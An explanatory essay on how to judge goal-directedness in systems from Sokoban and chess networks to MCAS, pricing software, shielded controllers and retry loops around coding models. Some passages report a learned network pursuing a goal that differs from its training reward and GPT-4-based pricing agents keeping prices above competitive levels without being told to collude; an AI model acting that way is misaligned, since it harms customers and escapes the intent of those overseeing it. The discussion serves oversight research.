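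A plan starts when boxes and targets activate nearby squares in the path channels. The network's connections extend this activity one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same connections carry back along a blocked path until the path disappears and another can replace it. If there are two possible routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Using this knowledge, the researchers multiplied the path-extending connections by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level.

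The activity that marks the target squares plays much the same role as the line `goal = (4, 1)` in A*. It shapes the path, which determines the moves. These experiments show a network using information about its surroundings to choose moves, whereas the theorems about world models show only that competent systems contain such information.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a learned system that pursues goals by its own internal reasoning. They found that what it pursues differs slightly from what its training rewarded. The training reward included a small penalty per step, but the path channels don't record path length. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the researchers used this timing to make it take the longer of two routes. Its preference for short routes therefore comes from the timing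 of the computation, so someone looking only for a stored preference would miss it.

The detailed analysis covers one network playing one puzzle, but the researchers also found the main features in four other networks they trained separately.

### Look-ahead and rules of thumb

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a trained network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network might choose moves using only rules of thumb about the current board, such as favouring a knight move that attacks two pieces at once. To test whether it also considers later moves, they collected about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker version could not.

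The researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. When they did this in one of the middle layers for the square where the player's second move would land, the chance of the correct first move fell by as much, on average, as a drop from 50% to 13%. No other square had nearly as much effect, except the altered square and the square where the first move would land.

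The network also contains about 1.5 million numbers that control how information passes between squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of them to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple probe identified the player's best second move with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead in some positions, not all. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varies greatly between positions.

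The network may find the best move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move and the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, but its late layers favoured safer play, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the network's internal activity away from safer play, it found the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

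The network also produces a separate estimate of who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. We could say that the network has the goal of winning but pursues it imperfectly, or that it has tendencies, including look-ahead and caution, that usually lead to winning. The mechanistic view doesn't specify how much influence a state must have on a system's actions to count as the system's goal.

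Some learned abilities seem to consist entirely of narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models do arithmetic largely by combining many simple heuristics. For example, a neuron may activate when a number in the question falls within a certain range and make certain answers more likely. These rules often produce the answer together, though none does so alone. We therefore can't tell whether a network plans just from knowing that it learned its behaviour.

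### A language model's map of a maze

Large language models are harder to interpret than the Sokoban network. To reconstruct the maze as GPT-OSS-20B represented it, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it began reasoning about a move. They trained a small network to predict from this activity whether each square was a wall, open floor, the target or the model's own position.

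This small network classified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 mazes its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, the kind that had worked for Sokoban. The reconstructed maps were blurred and often showed the target on several neighbouring squares. But the best guesses for the target's and the model's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes.

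On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best available in the reconstructed maze, compared with about 87% in the real maze. The first figure seems to be evidence that the model was acting on the map, but the real maze explains its moves slightly better. We would expect the same result if the model represented the maze well and the researchers' small network read that representation badly. Even random moves would fit fairly often in open mazes, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the target.

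Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single best guess for each position hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed for several likely positions, the model's moves fitted the reconstructed mazes better than the real one, but this also makes the test easier to pass. The model's mistakes are more informative, since more than half of them fitted the reconstructed maze.

The model's activity also contained some information about later moves. A decoder could identify the next move 42% of the time from activity before the model reasoned, and 66% of the time from activity afterward. The decoder predicted longer sequences better from the earlier activity, but it still got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

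To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a maze in which the target or the model's position was different. Doing this in a single layer, at the points in the text where they had decoded the map, didn't change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the maze or immediately before the answer. This evidence is much weaker than the Sokoban evidence. The model's activity seems to represent the target, but the experiment didn't show that the decoded representation helps select its moves.

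### Copying a learned policy into rules

When a network is hard to read, researchers can try to replace it with something simpler, such as a decision tree. A decision tree chooses an action by asking a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. A thermostat's rule is a very small decision tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for copying a learned policy into a tree.

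VIPER first records what the trained network does as it plays and fits a decision tree to the record. When the tree then plays, its mistakes lead to situations the network rarely reached, so VIPER records what the network would do in those situations too and fits a new tree to the enlarged record. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

It also concentrates on situations where a mistake would be costly, by giving each one a weight:

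weight = value of the network's action − value of the worst action

The values are estimates of the future score. In Pong, a game like table tennis, the paddle's movement may hardly matter while the ball is far away, so the weight is close to 0. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the right move might be worth 10 points and the wrong one 9, so the weight is 1.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
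|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees earned perfect scores. The tree for the pole has one question and two possible actions. On Atari Pong, a method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

A tree with a perfect score can still differ from the network. Bastani and colleagues used an automatic checker on the tree for simplified Pong and found that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth. The original network didn't make this mistake. They fixed the tree by adding a question, then proved that the new tree never loses.

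*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to settings with several agents, while *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) also extends the method, turning trees into short Python programs whose tests can compare two quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, but they failed to control two simulated legged robots.

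Reading these programs can reveal a rule of thumb that would go unnoticed in ordinary play. One of the six questions in a program for Pong used the height of the opponent's paddle. This normally works because the paddle's height has a 99.9% correlation with the ball's, but it fails if the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. When Kohler and colleagues replaced the paddle's height with the ball's, the program played well both in the normal game and in the version where the opponent stops.

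They also edited a program for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine picks up divers. The training reward gave no points for bringing divers to the surface, and the original program saved at least one diver in only 18.6% of games. After the researchers added a single rule to go up when carrying a diver, the program saved at least one in 98.5% of games. The new rule consists of a condition and an action, and neither refers to rescuing anyone.

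When a decision tree replaces a neural network, it is unclear whether the tree keeps the network's goal. By behavioural measures, the two have the same goal if they act alike. Butlin would deny that the tree has a goal, because it only learned to imitate. On the mechanistic view, the answer depends on what the network contained.

VIPER copied a DQN that plays Atari Pong into a decision tree. The DQN chooses actions using estimates of future score, which arguably represent an outcome. VIPER uses these estimates to decide which situations matter most, but the finished tree contains only questions and actions. It has lost something the mechanistic view counts as relevant, though it still gets a perfect score.

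This loss matters less for tasks that don't require planning. If a tree with one question is enough to balance a pole, a network that balances it need not be planning either. But in Sokoban the network has to find a new route for each layout, and a small tree could hardly contain all those routes. When a policy fits into a few simple rules, that is some evidence that it was not planning its actions.

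Kohler and colleagues also copied a human expert's policy for fertilising maize into a program, which chose exactly the same amounts as the expert's rule. This program and the one for Pong are both short lists of if-statements, so a reader could not tell from their form which came from a trained network and which from a person's rule.

### Looking for a task in the weights

A network and a tree may behave alike but have very little in common inside. Rajcic and Søgaard see this as a general problem for the mechanistic view, since different systems can implement the same goal in radically different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear classifiers, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two groups of points, but the groups' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then trained another classifier to predict which task each of these had learned, using only its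 raw weights. Once there were enough examples for a reliable result, the predictions were no better than chance.

Identifying a network's task from its weights can be difficult, partly because different weights can do the same job. A network that multiplies a number by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as one that multiplies it by −1 and then by −6, because the product of the weights is 6 in both cases. A classifier that doesn't combine the weights in the right way may therefore miss information they contain. It would probably be much easier to identify the task by giving each network some points to sort.

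The experiment's classifier is also very different from the systems that people worry about. Sorting points is a poor substitute for pursuing a goal, because the classifier's answer doesn't affect what it has to sort next. Taufeeque and colleagues had more success with a harder case. They traced the Sokoban network's planning to particular connections and found similar connections in separately trained networks. The failed experiment gives reason to doubt that one detector could find goals in every kind of network, but researchers can still study one kind at a time.

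Rajcic and Søgaard also question whether a goal needs an inner representation. They cite a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), which found brain activity in mice that tracked the animals' progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it, as the right-hand-rule robot does when it leaves a maze.

They add that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse searching for cheese might be aware only of searching for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, we might not be able to tell which of the two to call its goal, even from a perfect reading of the mouse's brain. We would learn more by putting something else yellow in the maze and watching where the mouse went.

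## Fixed-rule systems in use: an aircraft controller and pricing software

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without any instruction from the pilots. Engineers wrote the rule MCAS followed, so finding out what it was doesn't require decoding a trained network. Official investigators described the rule in detail after two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

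### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit higher and further forward. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that when the aircraft was close to a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. MCAS restored the required feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, in the direction that lowers the nose.

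The rule used the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle gets too large. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, the original MCAS acted only if the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle was above a threshold. The threshold depended on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

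When all the conditions held, MCAS moved the stabiliser by an amount it calculated from the measured angle and the speed. A single command could move the stabiliser at most 2.5° at low speeds and 0.65° at high speeds, out of a possible 4.2° of nose-down travel. Once the measured angle fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

Pilots could interrupt or reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but using the switches also reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they let go, MCAS issued another command. Resetting made sense if, as the designers assumed, pilots always held the switches long enough to bring the aircraft back into balance.

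### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor on its left side that read about 21° too high. MCAS was using that sensor. At one point the left sensor gave an angle of 18° and the right one gave −3°.

The crew first retracted the flaps about two minutes after take-off, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for most of the next three minutes, and then retracted them for the rest of the flight. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands in the remaining six and a half minutes, or about one every 15 seconds, and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots.

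For most of that time the captain countered each command well enough to stay near 5,000 feet. He then handed control to the first officer, apparently without mentioning how much nose-up trim he had been applying. The stabiliser was then at 5.4 units, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down.

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down command | Setting reached | First officer's nose-up input |
|---|---|---|---|
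| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds, in two parts |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds |

By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with about 100 pounds of force, and the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The recording stopped at 23:31:54. All 189 people on board died.

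A different crew had flown the same aircraft the evening before with the same faulty sensor. After 12 activations, they used a pair of cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the captain then reconnected the motor, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

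### What MCAS was holding steady

The pilots moved the stabiliser one way, and MCAS kept moving it back. Someone who saw only the record of these movements might conclude that MCAS was trying to maintain a target. KNKT uses similar language when it says that the software "continues to work against" the pilots.

Powers's test for the controlled variable gives a different answer. If MCAS had been holding the stabiliser at a chosen position, it would have met a small push from the pilots with a small correction and stopped at the same place every time. But the FAA found that each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of where it already was. Suppose each command moves it 2.5° nose-down and the pilots reverse only 1° each time. The stabiliser is 1.5° from where it started after one round and 3° after two, and the third command drives it to the 4.2° limit.

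The two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 21° throughout flight 610, and MCAS followed the faulty one. The right-hand sensor shows that the aircraft's true angle of attack was never too high, so MCAS wasn't holding that angle steady either.

A thermostat keeps the heating on until the thermometer shows 21°C, but MCAS issued one command of limited size and issued another only after the pilots had used their trim switches. Even the angle-of-attack reading was therefore not quite a controlled variable. Using the switches reset MCAS, and these resets produced much of what looked like determined resistance. KNKT lists three ways the crew could have recovered, one of which was to stop using the switches so that MCAS would not reset.

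### How the different criteria classify it

By the 1943 definition, MCAS is at best a marginal case of control by feedback. Its output affected the angle it measured, and it undid its own command when the angle fell. But it set the size of each command from the angle reading and the aircraft's speed, so it was closer to the snake's strike than to a torpedo's steering. This fits Wright's distinction between a behaviour's function and its goal well, because the function of MCAS was to give the column the right feel, but the conditions that triggered it did not include how hard the pilots had to pull.

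Dennett's test depends on what the observer knows. An engineer with the rule could predict every command, including the five-second wait, without mentioning a goal. The Lion Air pilots didn't have the rule, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals and training. For them, "it is trying to push the nose down" would have been useful, since it correctly predicts that the next command will also be nose-down. But it also wrongly suggests that MCAS would keep pushing if they left their switches alone, so it would have hidden one way out of the danger.

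MCAS fails the adaptation test. It repeated the same kind of command no matter how badly the earlier ones had turned out, and it never checked the second sensor. It also fails to meet the mechanistic view's criterion, because its threshold, timer and formula for the size of each command don't represent any outcome that MCAS compared with alternatives.

So MCAS has little or no goal-directedness by most of the criteria, and less than a thermostat. That does not imply that it was safe, and its effects were hard to foresee even though its rule was written down. KNKT reports that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully cancel each command. Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted activation had covered a movement of 0.6°, the limit in the original design, but not the later limit of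 2.5°. The engineers understood the software but misjudged how it would interact with a faulty sensor and a startled crew.

The second crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, followed a similar pattern. The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right sensor's. According to the NTSB, the crew disconnected the stabiliser's motor while the aircraft was still out of balance. They apparently reconnected it later and made two very short nose-up inputs. Five seconds after that, MCAS issued another nose-down command.

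Boeing repaired MCAS with another set of fixed rules. The new software ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5°, allows one command for each episode of high readings, and stops moving the stabiliser before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft with the column. Boeing says these changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from happening again. Engineers could design these rules without deciding whether MCAS had a goal.

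### The book that cost $23 million

In the MCAS case, two pilots worked against a single rule, but two rules can also interact to produce a result that neither specifies. In April 2011 a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics, from Amazon. Used copies cost about $35, but two sellers were offering new copies, the cheaper one for $1,730,045.91.

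Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out what was happening. Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. The second then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is an increase of about 27%. On 8 April the dearer copy cost $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds later, on 18 April, it cost $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for postage. At this rate a book that began at $100 would reach the same price in about 52 days.

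Each rule makes sense by itself. The first seller probably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut its only rival. Eisen guessed that the second had no copy and planned to buy one from the first if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Neither seller could have wanted a price that no customer would pay. The outcome depended only on whether the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. With the first seller's rule unchanged, any mark-up by the second of more than about 0.17% would have raised the price without limit, though a small one would have done so much more slowly.

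Powers's test also distinguishes the rules from the result here. Each rule holds the ratio between the two prices steady. If one seller changes its price, the other's program restores the ratio at the next update. But nothing holds the price itself steady. On 19 April the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. The second seller's price soon became $134.97, 1.270589 times as much. If the pair had been aiming at a price in the millions, we would expect them to reverse the drop. Instead, they kept calculating new prices from the latest ones.

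Case reports like these are good evidence that a system can do serious harm, and can keep undoing people's corrections, without learning anything or representing a goal. One clear example of each is enough to show that it can happen. Neither case shows that the system had a goal, even though both produced a striking pattern in one direction, because each report describes only one set of conditions and the written rule already explains the pattern.

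### Pricing programs that learn

Economists worry more about pricing software that learns, because it might discover how to keep prices high without anyone telling it to. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, the method from which DQN developed. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every sale period it adjusts one entry:

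new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the estimates change, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the basic version, two programs competed, each choosing among 15 prices. A situation consisted of both programs' previous prices, so there were 225 situations. The programs tried prices at random, but less often over time.

In most settings, the programs ended up earning between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over ordinary competition, without exchanging any messages. Once the programs' choices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and over the next several periods both prices rose back to roughly their earlier levels. The program that was forced to cut its price usually lost more than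 it gained.

Because this was an intervention, it supports a stronger conclusion than the high prices alone could. Two programs that had never tried low prices would also charge a lot, but we would not particularly expect them to react to a rival's cut. In the same study, prices came much closer to the competitive level when the programs gave little weight to future profit, as we would expect if the threat of lower profits later was keeping prices up.

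The programs, however, needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one price an hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years. A company could train its program faster in a simulation, but the simulated rivals would have to resemble the real ones. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) also argued that some seemingly collusive results come from programs exploring too little rather than from a sophisticated strategy.

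By the time of the test, each program was in effect a table that gave one price for each of 225 situations. A person could have typed in the same table, and it would have punished price cuts in the same way. "Punishment" describes the pattern well, but an entry that sets a low price in response to a low price needn't represent the rival or its future behaviour. The programs' estimates of profit are a better candidate for a represented goal, and the typed copy would not contain them.

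Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market and asked them to seek long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Within a few hundred periods, the agents charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the instructions' wording affected how much more. The agents also wrote plans for themselves, and experiments on these plans suggested that concern about price wars helped keep prices high. This is stronger evidence of sensitivity to consequences than a fixed table can give. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and these results may not carry over to its successors.

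### Simple rules that raise prices

Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that very simple rules can keep prices high, as learning programs can. This makes the rule of thumb less useful to a competition authority. In their account, prices stay high because one seller can respond quickly to another's price and the other seller knows it.

Suppose two shops sell similar goods and have no costs. At prices of p and r pounds, the first shop sells

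120 − 20p + 10r

items a week, and the second shop's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. If each shop picks its best price while taking the other's as given, both charge £4 and earn £320. Now suppose the second shop installs a program that always charges 5% less than the first. The first shop knows that any cut it makes will bring an immediate cut from its rival, so it has less to gain from being cheap. Its sales become 120 − 10.5p, and its best price is £5.71. The program then charges £5.43. The first shop earns about £343 and the second about £372, and the customers pay for both increases.

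The program uses a single multiplication to undercut its rival every time. It has no estimate of profit, even though constant undercutting looks like fierce competition. It would follow its rival to a ruinous price as readily as to a profitable one, as the booksellers' programs did. In this example, only the person running the first shop chooses a price based on its consequences.

Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers in the United States. Some retailers changed their prices within hours, others only once a week. The faster ones responded to the slower ones' changes and generally charged less, as in the example. Brown and MacKay used a model fitted to these data to estimate that this kind of pricing raised average prices by about 5% compared with a market in which all sellers set prices at the same time. That figure depends on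 the model, because nobody observed the same market without the software.

German petrol stations come closer to providing such a comparison. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), using price records from around the time pricing software became widely available. They had no list of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Stations with no competitor nearby did not increase their profit margins after apparently adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

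This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since a program that merely predicted demand better should have helped the isolated stations too. In an earlier version of the study, margins began to rise only about a year after both competitors had adopted the software. The researchers took this as a sign that the programs had gradually learned not to undercut each other. That is plausible, but station owners could also have spent the year adjusting their settings. The researchers could not see the code, and both a learned table and a simple matching rule can produce high margins. To tell which was in use, someone would have to cut the price at a real petrol station and record how its neighbour responded, as Calvano and colleagues did in simulation.

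## Oversight of systems that combine written rules and learned parts

The pricing software at the German petrol stations may have combined written rules with learned behaviour. Companies often surround a trained network with hand-written limits, tests, loops and ordinary controllers. To work out what such a system pursues, an overseer needs to know which component makes it continue after a setback, which lets it change its approach, and which stores its target. These may be three different components.

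### Rules that filter a learned policy

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues put a filter called a shield between a learned policy and the world. People write down what must never happen, and a program uses these rules to work out which actions to block.

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Users draw off up to 1 litre a second, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. Once the valve opens or closes, it has to stay that way for three seconds. A learned policy operates the valve to save energy, but the tank must never run dry or overflow.

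With the valve closed, the tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds, so the shield must prevent the valve from closing when 3 litres or less remain. With the valve open, the tank can gain 6 litres in that time, so the shield must prevent it from opening at 94 litres or more. The shield also has to open the valve when the tank is nearly empty and close it when nearly full, but otherwise the learned policy controls the valve.

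The shield works much like a thermostat. If someone keeps draining the tank, it keeps opening the valve. If the shield also blocked dangerous actions during training, the network may never have had to learn to avoid an empty tank, though an observer who saw only the water level might conclude that it had. Running the network in a simulation without the shield would show whether it had learned this.

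In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted controller can overrule a complicated one. A well-known example, used on American F-16 fighters since 2014, overrules human pilots, but the same system could overrule a neural network. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control.

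Unlike a thermostat, this filter predicts an outcome and acts to prevent it. On the mechanistic view, there is more reason to attribute a goal to the filter than to a learned policy that only reacts to its current input. So the hand-written part of a hybrid system may be more goal-directed than the learned part.

### A loop around a language model

In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley described a very simple way to run a coding model. A one-line script gives the model a file of instructions, waits for it to finish and starts it again with the same file, indefinitely. He called the method Ralph, after a character in *The Simpsons*. A version that stops when the work passes a check has three steps:

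1. Ask the model to change the code so that the tests pass.
2. Run the tests.
3. If any test fails, go back to step 1.

This persistence comes from the loop, because a single model call has none. But the loop contains no knowledge of programming and would call a random text generator just as often.

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, independently of the others. The chance that the loop has succeeded within n attempts is

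1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is 65% after 10 attempts and 99% after 44. With enough attempts, the system almost always succeeds, even though the model in it usually fails on a single attempt and has not been retrained.

Real problems vary more than this. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model attempt real software repairs up to 250 times each. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Some problems must therefore have been so hard for the model that repeated attempts helped little.

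The calculation also assumes that the attempts differ. If the model is deterministic and the loop restores the original code before sending the same instructions, every attempt will be identical, so if the first fails, they all will. Randomness can make the attempts differ, but the loop could instead include the attempt number in the instructions or take its random seeds from a fixed list. The whole system would then be deterministic and still try different solutions until one passed.

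Sending the error messages back to the model lets the system adapt. If a message shows that a file has moved, the model can look for it elsewhere.

The tests define the target. If someone replaces them with tests that require a different date format, the same loop and frozen model will work towards a different program. The target includes only what the tests check, so if they miss a bug, the loop stops with the bug still there, just as a thermostat stops heating a cold room when someone holds a candle to its sensor.

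Whether the arrangement looks goal-directed depends on where we draw its boundary, which is the general point of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*.

| What we count as the system | Continues after failure? | Changes its approach? | Where is the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | No | No, it makes one attempt | In the instructions |
| The loop alone | Yes | No | In the tests |
| The loop and the model | Yes | Yes, if the model receives the errors | In the tests |
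| The loop, the model and the programmer | Yes | Yes, and the programmer can change the tests | Partly in the programmer's mind |

The most useful way to predict what will happen to the code is to count the loop and the model as one system. The loop stops only when it gets a particular result. A simple washing machine also repeats its cycle, but it stops after a set number of rinses, whether or not the clothes are clean.

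Miehling and colleagues argue that simple parts can combine into a system with more agency than any of them has alone. They grade a system partly on how well it represents the outcomes of its actions. In their account, a language model represents only correlations between prompts and responses, whereas a self-driving car models how steering and braking will affect its position. The retry loop partly makes up for a weak model of outcomes by running the tests, which show what each attempt achieved.

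The loop stops when the tests pass, and it doesn't restart if a colleague breaks the code an hour later. Many software teams have a server that reruns their tests after every change. If a failure on that server restarted the loop, the combined system would keep the code working much as a thermostat keeps a room warm. So a reviewer who has tested only the language model doesn't yet know how persistent the finished product will be.

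### Learned targets and retuned rules

In data-centre cooling, the learned part may set the target while an ordinary controller maintains it. In 2018 Google and DeepMind described neural networks that controlled cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system chose the settings that should use the least energy within its safety limits, and the local control system checked them before applying them. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

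*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Jerry Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method that saved about 9% of energy at one commercial building and 13% at another. The program adjusted set points, such as the temperature of the chilled water, and the buildings' existing controllers maintained them.

Suppose a controller is keeping the water at 7°C. If someone warms the water slightly for a minute, the controller cools it back to 7°C, so Powers's test would identify the water temperature as the controlled variable over a few minutes. On a cold night, the learned part may raise the set point to 9°C to save energy, and the controller will then maintain 9°C. Over a month, the set point would keep changing, and energy use would explain the changes better.

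The ordinary controller provides the persistence at short timescales, while the learned part provides most of the adaptation. Engineers chose the larger target of saving energy. If the connection to the learned part fails, the controller can use a default set point to keep the water at a steady temperature, but the system no longer searches for energy savings.

People can also adapt a system themselves. Many traffic lights follow fixed timing plans, which engineers revise after studying the traffic. Google's Green Light project uses driving data to model traffic at a junction and suggest changes to the plan. The city's engineers decide whether to adopt them. By October 2023, the project covered 70 junctions in 12 cities.

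A fixed-time traffic light can't respond to traffic, so it will stay green for an empty road while cars wait on the other one. The light and the engineers who retime it may still reduce queues together year after year, but the engineers have the goal and do the adapting. They can adapt the timing only as often as they review it, so a bad plan stays in use until somebody notices. Similarly, Boeing rewrote the rules for MCAS only after people had died.

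### What determinism gives an overseer

Overseers have good reasons to want deterministic components, including the ability to replay failures. Given the same starting state and inputs, a deterministic system repeats a failure exactly, so an investigator can change one input and see whether the failure disappears. This requires a record of every input that affects the result, which for a language model on a busy server may include other users' requests. An operator can also replay a system that uses random numbers by recording the seed.

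Another benefit is exhaustive testing, at least for small systems. Someone could check all 82 of the thermostat's combinations of reading and heating state in an afternoon. A controller with ten sensors, each giving one of 41 readings, has about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ possible inputs, which would take more than 400 years to check at a million tests a second.

Formal verification can sometimes cover all those cases without testing each one, by proving that a property holds for every input. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers assigned penalties to near-collisions and unnecessary alerts, and computed a large table of advice that kept the expected penalty low. Researchers then trained small neural networks to reproduce the table. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that these networks had several safety properties throughout specified ranges of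 inputs, and found inputs for which other properties failed.

Written rules also make it easier to say who is responsible for a decision. Porcelli (2026), in *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, describes combining language models with written decision models, so that business managers own the decision logic and auditors can examine it.

None of this shows that a system has no goal. The route-finding program A* is deterministic and easy to replay, and it stores its goal in a readable line of code. The advice in ACAS Xu's table came from minimising a cost function. A proof can even be evidence that a system reliably achieves an outcome. For example, Bastani and colleagues proved that their corrected decision tree never loses at simplified Pong, which is what they wanted it to do.

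Proofs about outcomes also depend on assumptions about the surroundings. We can prove from the thermostat's rule alone that it never turns the heating on when the reading is above 21°C. To prove that the room stays above 18°C, we also need assumptions about the heater, the walls and the weather. MCAS followed its rule, but pilots did not respond as its engineers had assumed.

### How European law defines an AI system

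The European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. Article 3(1) defines these as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, may adapt after release and, for "explicit or implicit objectives", infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that carry out operations automatically based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

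The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) show that the legal line is more complicated than the rule of thumb about thermostats and learning systems, which the recital resembles when read on its own. The Commission approved the draft on 6 February 2025, and the final text is dated 29 July 2025.

The European Commission does not require a system to keep learning after release, so a frozen network can count as AI. It also accepts some methods that don't learn from data, including expert systems, such as early programs for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from rules and facts supplied by human experts. A system's objectives may be explicit, such as a cost function written by a developer, or implicit, meaning that someone could deduce them from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions.

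Some systems that learn from data fall outside the definition, such as a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The Commission accepts that such simple predictors may use machine learning, but excludes them because they can do so little. Learning from data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to count as AI under the legal definition.

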